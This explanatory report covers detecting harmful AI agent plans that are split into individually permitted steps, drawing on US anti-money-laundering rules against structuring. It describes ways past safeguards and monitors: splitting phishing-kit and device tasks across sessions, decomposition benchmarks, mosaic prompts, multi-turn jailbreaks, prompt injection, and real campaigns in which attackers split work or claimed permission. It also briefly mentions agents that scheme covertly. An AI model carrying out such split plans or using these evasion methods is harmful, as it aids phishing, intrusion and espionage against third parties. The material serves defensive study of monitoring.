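# Detecting harmful AI agent plans split into individually permitted actions, with lessons from anti-money-laundering

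## The problem and its older form in banking

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. A *decomposed plan* is a harmful plan carried out as several actions, each of which a safety check would permit if it judged that action alone. To detect such a plan, a monitoring system has to assess actions together across steps, separate conversations and sometimes accounts, without flagging the many people whose normal work looks similar. Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades, because money launderers split large sums of cash into deposits small enough to avoid a reporting rule.

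In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) split the making of a phishing kit, which is a fake login page plus a message that lures someone into typing a password there, into five steps. The steps were to look up an employee, work out the person's email address, copy the login page of the employee's organisation, draft an email about a password reset, and add a link to the email. Recruiters routinely look up employees, web developers copy login pages, and IT departments send password-reset emails with links. Isak and Dressman gave each step to a freshly started agent and passed along only the finished product that the next step needed, so no single agent saw the whole kit.

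A person with $28,500 in cash might deposit $9,500 at each of three branches of the same bank. US banks must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, but none of the three tellers handles that much. A shop might well take in $9,500 in a good week, so each deposit looks ordinary, and only someone who sees all three has a reason to ask questions.

### Agents, sessions, traces and monitors

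The agent in the phishing example had tools to search the web, fetch a page, save a file, start a server and send an email. One continuous run of an agent is a *session*. Unless it has a memory system, the agent keeps nothing from one session to the next, while the person giving it work keeps every file and remembers what each one is for. Isak and Dressman base their argument on this difference.

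A *trace* is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in a session. A *monitor* is a separate system that reads an agent's activity and raises alerts or blocks actions. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), monitors trained for this job usually take in the name of the tool, the arguments the agent passed to it, and the result. Some score each step, and others score the trace as a whole. This choice matters a lot when a plan is decomposed, because a monitor that evaluates each step without the earlier ones has only the login page or only the email to judge.

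One trace from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a test collection for monitors, illustrates the timing. It has 72 messages, numbered from 0, and mixes an adversary's requests with unrelated harmless ones. None of the adversary's requests is the harm itself. For the first 25 messages, the agent does nothing worse than run searches, write a document and open an account. Message 25 commits it to emailing a company's staff from that account, and a human or automated rater, working blind, marked this as the first message whose action is harmful in itself. The agent begins to execute the final harmful goal at message 68. The stretch from the first harmful commitment to the execution is the *harm window*, when a monitor has a harmful action to respond to and can still act in time. Here it lasts 44 messages, but the median for decomposed plans in the benchmark is 10, so a monitor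 usually has far less time.

The trace is synthetic (a language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and the tool outputs). It is also easier to detect than the phishing kit, because it contains one action that looks bad by itself. When someone spreads a plan over several sessions, there may be no such action in any of the traces.

Such plans can come from more than one source, most obviously the user. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a spying campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, and broke their attacks into "small, seemingly innocent tasks". The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Fortune, 2025).

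A plan can also come from text that an outsider plants in what the agent reads, such as instructions hidden in a web page or an incoming email. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The user may then be the victim, and a monitor that rates users by their apparent intentions would be rating the wrong person. Isak and Dressman want monitors to record where a request came from separately from what the agent produced in response. They argue that a request inside untrusted content should count as an injection even if it sounds harmless.

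The agent may also form the plan itself. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* surveys several monitors that target this case. They look for hidden malicious behaviour over long traces, or for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues aims that nobody gave it. Banking has no good counterpart, because the tools a launderer uses, such as deposit slips, cannot form plans. The source of the plan determines which activity a monitor should add up. For a malicious user, it is the activity of the account. For planted text, it may be the activity linked to the document that carried the instructions. For a misbehaving agent, it is the agent's own work, possibly for many innocent users at once.

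### How US institutions report cash

Most countries have anti-money-laundering rules. The US rules are convenient for comparison because the central one is based on a single number and the government publishes figures on how the reports filed under them perform. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, administers the rules under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. About 335,000 banks, casinos, money transmitters and other filers send reports to FinCEN, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Law enforcement agencies search these reports.

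An institution files a *currency transaction report* (CTR) when a person's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whatever the reason for them. A *suspicious activity report* (SAR) requires judgement. A bank files one on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity, were designed to evade the reporting rules, or make no sense for that customer. FinCEN received 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025.

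*Structuring* means splitting cash transactions to escape a reporting rule. It is a crime even when the money was obtained legally. FinCEN's leaflet *Notice to Customers* gives the example of John, who sells a truck for $15,000. To avoid a report, he deposits $7,500 in the morning and takes the other $7,500 to a different employee later that day. He could face up to five years in prison.

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes how the system grew in stages. Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972. In 1987 it added a requirement to combine related transactions, because people were depositing just under the threshold. In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious activity reports (SARs), which added a duty to report on suspicion.

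### Three tools against structuring

An *aggregation rule* treats several transactions as one. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual US bank examiners use, tells banks to combine cash transactions from all their branches over one business day if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person. The three deposits of $9,500 count as a single deposit of $28,500, so the bank must file a CTR. The rule is easy to state and program, but it is also easy to evade, because the same three deposits made on three different days would not be combined.

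*Behaviour monitoring* addresses that gap by comparing an account's activity over a longer period with known warning signs and with what is normal for the customer. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a reply to an institution that had asked how far its duty went, confirmed that deposits on different days fall outside the daily sum but can still be structuring, so banks need systems that detect them. One warning sign in the FFIEC examiners' manual is a person regularly making several cash-machine deposits below some threshold. Another is a customer paying small amounts, usually under $3,000 each, into several accounts, then combining the money in one account and sending it abroad.

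Innocent people also show warning signs, so a warning sign can justify an inquiry but can't settle it alone. FFIEC's *Appendix G* gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. It tells banks to check the account's history and what they know of the customer before concluding that this is structuring. FinCEN (2025), together with the banking regulators, likewise said that transactions close to $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR.

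*Network analysis* follows money between accounts to detect *smurfing*, in which a launderer has many people each move a small amount so that no one account looks unusual. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes two typical shapes. In one, money passes from one account through a set of go-betweens to a single destination account. In the other, money from many accounts collects in one or a few and then goes out to many others. Real schemes vary the number of go-betweens and the order of the payments, as *BlazingAML* (2026) points out, so exact templates are a poor way to search for them. The same paper says current systems rely on rules and presents network analysis, combined with machine learning, as the promising addition.

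Banks need a mixture of detection mechanisms, for a reason that also applies to AI agents. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) lists 13 kinds of threat and concludes that no single mechanism covers them all. Its most telling example is structuring, which a neural network that learns from the order of events in an account cannot catch unless another component supplies the running total. The paper is weak evidence because it is a design team's account of its own system, but the logic is sound, since better analysis of individual events does not make up for a missing total.

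### Where the comparison strains, and what the reports yield

A bank can add up deposits without understanding them because they are all measured in dollars. An agent's actions, such as copying a login page and drafting an email, have no common unit, so someone must decide what they might be parts of before combining them. Combining individual actions, which is the easy part for banks, is therefore the hard part of monitoring agents.

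Those monitoring agents may also have much less time to act than banks do. A bank has 15 days to file a CTR and generally 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a SAR. An agent may start and finish a harmful plan within one session, so a report a month later would only document the harm. Structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, is also a crime in itself. It has no equivalent for agents, since splitting a job into small, separate tasks is a sensible way to use them.

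Data from banking also give some idea of how often mass-produced reports are used. GAO found that between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the CTRs filed in that period. A CTR is not an allegation, so an unread one is not quite a false alarm, but institutions still had to produce it. Two chairmen writing to FinCEN for the House Financial Services Committee (2026) said that 4% of SARs lead to follow-up inquiries. That figure comes from a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking industry group with an interest in lighter rules. A SAR that led to no follow-up may also still have been correct.

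The figures for the tax authority's criminal investigators are more favourable. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal year 2025 had at least one filing about the main subject. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing, though, so investigators seem to use the reports mostly as an archive to consult once they have a name. Of the investigations that did begin with a filing, about nine in ten began with a SAR, which rests on somebody's judgement, and fewer than one in ten with a CTR.

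Part of the volume comes from the CTR threshold, which has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that such an adjustment would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in each year since 2014. Treasury is considering higher thresholds for both reports and may take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

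### Counting what a monitor catches and whom it flags

Four numbers describe how well a monitor performs, and people easily confuse them. In a made-up example, a monitor examines 1,000 cases, each covering one user's activity over a month, and 20 of the users are assembling something harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
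| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

This monitor flags only 5% of harmless users, but three of every four alerts still concern a harmless user because the base rate of harmful users is so low. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, the same monitor would flag 400 of the harmful cases and 25 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 94%.

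Isak and Dressman tested a detector that judges each session alone, using a deliberately balanced set of 336 scenarios. Its alerts were nearly always right (96.2% precision), but it missed more than half of the attacks (44.6% recall). In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, recall might stay the same, but precision would fall.

Neither banks nor monitors of AI agents can detect every case of harm. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes that a rule FinCEN proposed in 2026 acknowledges that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction passing through it. For anyone building or judging a monitor of AI agents, the question is therefore how much split harm it can catch and how many harmless users it flags in the process.

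## Establishing that checks on single actions are not enough

Checking actions in combination requires storing what people do and linking it over time, so a defender should first find out whether checks on single actions already stop harmful plans split into separate actions. The basic test keeps the harmful task constant and varies how much of it the agent and its safety checks receive at once. If attackers succeed more often when the pieces arrive separately, the checks depended on receiving the pieces together.

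### One task, delivered three ways

Isak and Dressman ran this test on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One task was the phishing kit described earlier, and the other was assembling an incendiary device. They divided each task into steps in advance and delivered the steps in one of three ways: all in one prompt, one at a time within a single conversation, or each to a new agent. They ran every combination of model, task and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

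A language model compared the combined output with a list of components, eight for the phishing kit and six for the device. A run succeeded if it earned at least half the points. The success rate was 18.7% for one prompt, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The steps stayed the same, so splitting them across separate sessions was enough to double the success rate of a single prompt.

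Splitting could also have made the tasks harder, because an error in an early step leaves later agents without what they need. Isak and Dressman therefore sorted the failed runs into refusals and runs in which an agent lacked the context to continue. Fewer of the failures were refusals when the steps went to separate sessions. This fits their explanation that a model recognises a harmful purpose more easily when it has the whole chain in its context.

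Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. A defender who tested only those two would conclude that splitting makes no difference, so the test has to cover the models the defender deploys.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the 50% threshold and the equal weighting of components are conventions. Two of the eight phishing points also reward the absence of words such as "demo", and Claude Haiku 4.5 earned each of them in 11.7% of its runs although it never produced a login page or an email. Success requires four points, so those two are not enough alone, but they could help a partial result reach that threshold. On the other hand, every step of a task went to the same model family. An attacker who spread the steps over several companies' models might do better, and no single company would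 then have the full record.

### Whole tasks refused, their parts carried out

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested a wider range of harm. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records or tampering with invoices. The tasks are set in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and chat. A language model split the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, about six per task.

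The researchers gave each subtask on its own to three guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On average, the guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign. This is mainly a check on how well the benchmark was built, since the model that wrote the subtasks had instructions to make them look harmless. But it means an ordinary language model can produce such subtasks in bulk. Even if every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, a single guard would have raised an alert on only about a fifth of the tasks.

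Agents behaved much like the guards. Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Splitting the tasks raised their rate of full success from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. These figures are more reliable than a language model's judgment of text, because about three quarters of the checks looked for concrete changes in the simulated company, such as a new database row. Split tasks usually failed because of technical mistakes, and refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of any agent's failures.

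The jump is far larger than in Isak and Dressman's experiment because splitting a DecompBench task changes its wording as well as its delivery. The whole task states its harmful goal outright, whereas Isak and Dressman's single prompt already contained the innocently worded steps. Their smaller increase is therefore the better guide to what an attacker gains from separate sessions alone, and so to what a defender might recover by linking those sessions.

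DecompBench also helps explain why an attacker would split a task instead of using a model without safeguards. Kothamasu and colleagues gave 253 whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. The model never refused, but it didn't complete any of the tasks. An attacker needs a capable model for tasks this difficult, and the capable models in the test usually refused when given the whole task.

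### Why a better check on each action may not help

Hu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that training a stronger guard model cannot solve this problem once the pieces look enough like normal traffic. They study systems in which several agents each produce a fragment and a final agent assembles them. The monitor has a *view* of each fragment, such as the text of one message.

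They separate two properties of an attack:

- An attack is *locally benign* if every fragment is harmless in the monitor's view but the assembled object is harmful.
- An attack is *ε-locally indistinguishable* if, at every position in the sequence, what the monitor reads during attacks has nearly the same distribution as what it reads during normal use. The two distributions may differ by at most ε in *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of observations. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

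Local benignness makes the attack a genuine case of split harm, but it does not by itself defeat a monitor. Harmless-looking fragments might still be oddly long or use unusual words. The limit on detection comes from indistinguishability, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Any monitor with this view amounts to a rule that gives each possible observation some probability of being flagged. This is as true of a large neural network as of a simple keyword filter.
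2. The monitor's recall is the average of that probability over attack fragments, and its false positive rate is the average over harmless fragments.
3. Recall minus the false positive rate therefore depends only on observations that are more common in one kind of traffic than in the other.
4. The best possible rule flags everything that is more common in attacks and nothing else. The difference between its recall and its false positive rate is then exactly the total variation distance, which is at most ε.

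In a made-up example, a monitor sees only the type of each action. Employee lookups make up 10% of harmless actions and 12% of attack actions, web page edits make up 30% of both, and emails make up the rest. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.02. A monitor that flags every lookup has a recall of 12% and a false positive rate of 10%, and no rule based only on action type can raise recall more than two percentage points above the false positive rate.

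Raising an alarm whenever any step looks suspicious does not help much. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and, at the same distance of 0.02, 7% of attack steps. If flags on different steps are independent, it will flag about 35% of harmful six-step tasks, but also about 26% of harmless ones. If 2% of tasks are harmful, fewer than 3% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 2% if tasks were chosen at random. Under Hu and Wang's general bound for such rules, recall over the whole task cannot exceed the sum of the per-step false positive rates plus the sum of the distances. When the distances are small, a defender can raise recall mainly by accepting more false alarms.

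Like a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions one at a time, a bank teller who sees a single $9,500 deposit can't tell whether it is part of a larger scheme, and more training would not help. Totaling a customer's deposits for the day does help, because the bank can then consider them together.

The theorem does not establish that real attacks meet its condition. Hu and Wang measured AUROC rather than the distance between attack and normal traffic itself. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value well above 0.5 shows that the fragments differ from normal traffic, but a value near 0.5 shows only that this monitor found no difference.

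On one of their own test sets, a statistical monitor that read one fragment at a time scored about 0.48, roughly chance, while a simple probe that looked for pieces of code in each fragment scored 1.000. A defender whose monitor performs at chance should therefore try quite different detectors before concluding that single actions contain no evidence.

High benchmark scores can also mislead. On R-Judge, a benchmark for judging the safety of agent traces, Hu and Wang built a classifier that used only the length of each trace, and it scored 0.940. When they matched the attacks to harmless traces in length, detection fell to chance. A monitor that does well on such a benchmark may have learned how the benchmark's creators wrote their attacks.

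### What brings the evidence back

Hu and Wang tested when a monitor loses the evidence by splitting the same malicious program into three fragments and varying how much of it remained visible in each. A monitor that read one fragment at a time scored 1.000 when the encoding was conspicuous, but 0.60 when the fragments read like ordinary sentences. Similarly, a trained detector supplied with AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on crudely split attacks and about 0.50 when the fragments resembled normal tool output. Single-action checks are still worth having against careless attackers, because crude splitting leaves clues.

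Giving the AgentDojo detector all the fragments joined together left it at about 0.50. By contrast, a check for whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into one object scored 1.000. Hu and Wang then tested whether a monitor could stop the assembled program before it ran, with each method calibrated to flag 5% of harmless runs:

| What the monitor had | Attacks stopped, of 50 |
|---|---|
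| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All fragments, still encoded | 0 |
| All fragments, plus a language model's guesses at the hidden program | 6 |
| All fragments, in a trained prompt-injection detector | 10 |
| The assembled program, decoded with the known encoding | 50 |

The last row is an upper limit, since a real defender would rarely know the encoding in advance. The rows above it suggest that a longer trace alone is not enough, because the monitor also has to put the pieces together in a way that makes the harm recognisable.

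That form is fairly clear for programs but not for other kinds of harm. A monitor of code structure scored 0.956 on split programs but 0.406, worse than chance, on a harmful instruction in plain language. The phishing kit has no encoding to undo, so a monitor needs a list in advance of the components that make a kit. Isak and Dressman's detector starts from such lists, written by experts.

Even a defender who receives every request may be unable to detect an attack. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which concerns groups of agents that each gather a little information about a target, applies the same reasoning to this case. If attack and harmless traffic are equally common, the defender's best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two complete streams. If an attacker matches normal traffic exactly, TV is zero and the defender can only guess. The defender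 can then require more context (such as stronger proof of authorisation), disclose less, or accept some leakage. Assessing actions together still makes an attack harder, because the attacker must make the whole history look normal rather than just each action.

### Harmful knowledge from harmless answers

An attacker can split a request for harmful information into questions that are each permitted. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls these questions *mosaic prompts*. The attacker, who already knows how the parts fit together, asks for them in separate conversations and then combines the answers. An output filter can ensure that each answer is permitted but not that the combination is, because it has no access to the other conversations or the attacker's plan.

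In the extreme case, the argument applies even to the alphabet, since every forbidden text consists of permitted letters. Glukhov and colleagues accept that providing the letters is harmless, because anyone able to put them in the right order already knows the text. The danger depends on how much the attacker knows about how the parts fit together and how much the parts add to that knowledge, which defenders have to judge case by case. The researchers recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users, instead of hoping for a perfect filter.

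Mosaic prompts may never lead to a forbidden output that a filter could catch, unlike a multi-turn jailbreak, in which an attacker gradually talks a model into producing one. These jailbreaks are also a serious problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco's researchers attacked 15 proprietary models and succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time over several turns, compared with 2.2% to 64.9% in a single turn.

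Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring harm by what the attacker learns. Their measure compares the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the conversations:

leakage = confidence after × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before)

Multiplying by the final confidence separates useful knowledge from slightly better guesses. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is about 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second. In tests with 2024 models on hazardous biology questions, a small attacking model that split its questions scored 0.95 on this measure, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. It also triggered the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15.

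A provider could try to guarantee a limit on total leakage, but this would make its answers less useful to ordinary users. If each answer can leak at most ε, then k answers can leak at most kε, plus a term for how strongly the answers depend on one another. To cap the total, the provider must lower the limit for each answer as the number of questions a user may ask grows. Glukhov and colleagues give an example of a mechanism that returns the real answer with some probability and an empty one otherwise. Suppose the worst single answer leaks one unit, the provider allows one unit in total, and an attacker may ask 20 questions. Leaving aside the dependence term, each answer may leak only 0.05 units, so the mechanism returns a real answer 5% of the time. A harmless user who asks a question covered by the mechanism therefore gets, on average, 5% of the usual benefit.

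Part of this loss comes from judging each answer alone. The calculation assumes that an attacker can use unconnected conversations, so the mechanism cannot take earlier answers into account. A provider that can link a user's conversations could in principle keep a running total of leakage, as a bank does with cash, and withhold answers only when the total nears the limit. In practice, nobody knows how to calculate leakage for every harmful question and every user's prior knowledge.

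Another part of the loss would remain under any mechanism. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any such guarantee, a harmless user can learn much only if the knowledge they seek differs from what an attacker seeks, or if the answers also steer an attacker towards harmless conclusions. A chemistry student and a poisoner may need the same fact, so limiting what the poisoner learns also limits what the student learns.

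### What attackers' own records contain

Real attackers split their work. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) lists splitting risky actions across sessions and files among the effective ways around models' safeguards. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected prompt logs and project files from the machines of people using AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

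The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that could break into a network and keep access to it without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks, and no agent had the full objective. Their campaigns ran for several months and led to a series of break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

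Many of the other attackers did not need to split their plans. Often they said that they owned the system or had permission to test it, and the model complied without asking for proof. Models sometimes objected. One resisted helping with a tool for flooding targets with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic functions. When another refused to continue, the attacker moved to an uncensored model. The logs therefore show that attackers do split plans, but not how much harm depends on splitting.

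Talos could not always tell whether a user was a criminal or a security tester working for a client. For one credential-stealing operation, it recovered files but no conversations. A monitor reading the same activity has less time to resolve the same uncertainty.

Anthropic, the model's provider, discovered the espionage campaign mentioned earlier. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the attackers split the work into separate tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses and checking stolen passwords. Software outside the model kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions. The operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

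Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. So the accumulated activity provided the evidence that exposed the attack, as the theory would suggest, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. A slower attacker with fewer targets would have produced much less of this evidence.

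Neither investigation shows how many split attacks go unnoticed, so neither can be used to estimate the base rate of such attacks or a monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches. Talos could study only attackers careless enough to expose their files, and those files might record a model's refusal but not necessarily an alert inside the provider's systems. Anthropic could study only activity on its own models that its detection had picked up. To estimate recall, a defender has to run known split attacks through its own monitor and count the misses.

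## Choosing whose activity to add up, and over what period

A monitor that judges actions together needs two settings. The *entity* is whatever it adds up activity for, such as a user, a company or a shared file. The *window* is the period over which it adds up that activity. If either is too narrow, the pieces of a decomposed plan fall into different totals, and even an excellent detector never receives them together. If both are too wide, unrelated work by harmless people falls into one total and can look like a plan. US banking rules fixed both settings decades ago, so they are a useful place to study the effects of each choice.

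### The US rule, clause by clause

eCFR's *Aggregation*, the government's online text of section 1010.313 of title 31 of the federal regulations, sets out the aggregation rule in two paragraphs. The first counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one bank, so a customer can't start a new total at another branch. The second requires the bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge" that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

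The bank totals cash in and cash out separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has handled $12,000, but neither total passes $10,000, so the bank files no report. Deposits at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day.

The word "knowledge" could give banks a reason to remain ignorant. US examiners largely remove that incentive by checking whether a bank has systems or practices that combine cash transactions throughout the bank. According to FFIEC, the total must include cash-machine transactions, loan payments and currency exchanges as well as deposits at the counter. Canada left the incentive in place for years. *Large Cash Transaction and Electronic Funds Transfer Reporting Requirements* (2006), from the country's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, explained that the law did not oblige a business to build a system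 for detecting multiple deposits, but that a business with such a system had to report what it found. An AI provider makes a similar choice about what to know when it decides which activity to log and whether to record who was responsible for it.

If someone deposits $6,000 in the morning and another $6,000 at a different branch in the afternoon, the bank must file a CTR for $12,000 once it knows that the same person made both deposits. The bank must add the deposits together even if some of the money belongs to someone else. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) describes an employee who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 into the employer's account. The bank must report $11,000 because one person made both deposits.

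In the second case, someone deposits $9,000 on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday. The $18,000 total is larger than in the first case, but neither day's total passes $10,000, so the bank files no CTR. If the deposits had come on Saturday and Monday, both would have counted as Monday's, and the bank would have had to report them.

The third case concerns two companies with one owner. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, so common ownership alone does not justify adding their cash together. Evidence can overturn this presumption, for instance if the companies share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's bills from its account. Suppose a bank has concluded on such grounds that Companies A and B are not independent. If A's employee deposits $6,000 and B's employee deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000. It keeps adding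 the two companies' cash together from then on.

Combining too much activity also causes problems. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports on unrelated parties gave them no useful information. Some institutions that file the reports found the requirements for combining transactions unclear.

### Why the law turns to purpose

The two $9,000 deposits fall outside the daily total, but they may still be structuring, which section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code forbids. The regulations' definition of structuring omits nearly every limit in the aggregation rule. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the transactions can be of any amount, at several institutions and on several days, and the person can act alone or with others, as long as the purpose is to evade the report.

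The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks businesses such as check cashers and money transmitters. *Structuring* (2025), a chapter of the IRS manual, calls structuring "perfect" when a person spreads cash over several institutions and stays under $10,000 at each, so that none of them has to report it. Structuring is "imperfect" when the person visits several agents of one company, because the company's central computer still adds up the transactions.

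The leading case on a customer's purpose concerns Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash to put toward the debt. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to visit nearby banks. When Ratzlaf learned that banks had to report too, he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank.

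A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), with four justices dissenting. The law then punished only people who broke it "willfully", so the majority held that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid the reports. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, called structuring "not inevitably nefarious". Her examples included a business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and a depositor who fears that the bank's reports would make a burglary more likely.

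Congress responded the same year. According to the IRS, the government now has to show that the person knew about the reporting requirement, but no longer that the person knew structuring was illegal. Ginsburg's business owner would therefore be guilty today, while a neighbouring shop that deposits $9,500 twice a week because that is what it takes in would be innocent, even though the two shops' deposit records could be identical. Adding up the deposits over any period cannot distinguish the shops, because they differ in why they made the deposits.

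Under FinCEN's October 2025 guidance, amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, because a bank must file one for such transactions only when it has at least some reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the rules. Banks must still look for structuring, and how closely they look should depend on their products, locations and customers.

IRS examiners try to establish purpose by looking for innocent explanations and asking questions. The IRS warns them that accounting entries are not evidence of a violation. A shop may make several deposits a day because its insurance covers only a limited amount of cash on the premises. A customer who needs to wire $12,000 may send three transfers of $4,000 because a special offer on small transfers cuts the fee from $100 to $60. Examiners also ask whether the person had the full sum at the beginning. Someone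 who deposits $9,000 on each of two days chose to split the money if they had all $18,000 on the first day, but not if they earned $9,000 each day.

Splitting work is even weaker evidence of purpose when the customer is using an AI agent, because people ordinarily use agents this way. A rough counterpart to the question about the full sum is a user asking for a whole task, getting a refusal and then requesting its parts. The record then contains both the original task and the decision to split it. This is not conclusive, because people also rephrase harmless requests that a model has refused. In most cases a monitor will have only the parts and will have to judge them by what they produce together.

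### What people do near a fixed threshold

When a threshold is public, customers can work out how much they can do without attracting attention. In *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) measured how customers respond to such thresholds. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets most anti-money-laundering standards, recommended that cryptocurrency exchanges verify the identity of customers making transactions of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted this threshold, some told exchanges to screen every customer, and some had not yet changed their rules.

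Nershi collected 150 million trades from 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months in 2020. She compared the number of trades just below the threshold with the number expected from the rest of the distribution. She found an excess, which economists call *bunching*, at exchanges that screened customers only above the threshold, but not where exchanges had to screen everyone or in member countries that had not yet introduced the standards.

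People like round numbers, and a price just under 1,000 might be popular for reasons unrelated to screening. To test this, Nershi compared trades at exchanges in the British Virgin Islands before and after the threshold took effect. The share of trades $10 and $50 below it rose there, with no corresponding change at unregulated exchanges and no similar bunching below other round amounts. This is strong evidence that the rule changed behaviour, but weaker evidence of crime. Screening is free and customers go through it only once, so those who avoid it may plausibly have something to hide, but some law-abiding customers may just dislike sending their documents to an exchange.

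Secret thresholds might avoid the problem. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) looked for bunching at Spar Nord, a Danish bank that keeps its alert thresholds confidential. Jensen was affiliated with the bank. They grouped transactions by size, fitted a smooth curve to the sizes where they expected no manipulation, and used it to predict how many transactions to expect near the threshold. They then added the excess just below the threshold to the shortfall just above it. For example, if the curve predicts 4% of transactions in the band below and 3% in the band above, and the real figures are 4.6% and 2.7%, the result is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 percentage points. Resampling the data shows whether a result that large could be due to chance.

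In simulations, the method detected smurfing in every version of the test when launderers split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it worked in two of three versions with about 250,000 transactions and failed with about 50,000. In the bank's real data, mostly from 2019, Jensen and colleagues found no bunching just below the threshold and concluded that there was no evidence the threshold had leaked. This result is little help in estimating how much laundering the bank missed, because launderers who do not know the threshold cannot aim just below it.

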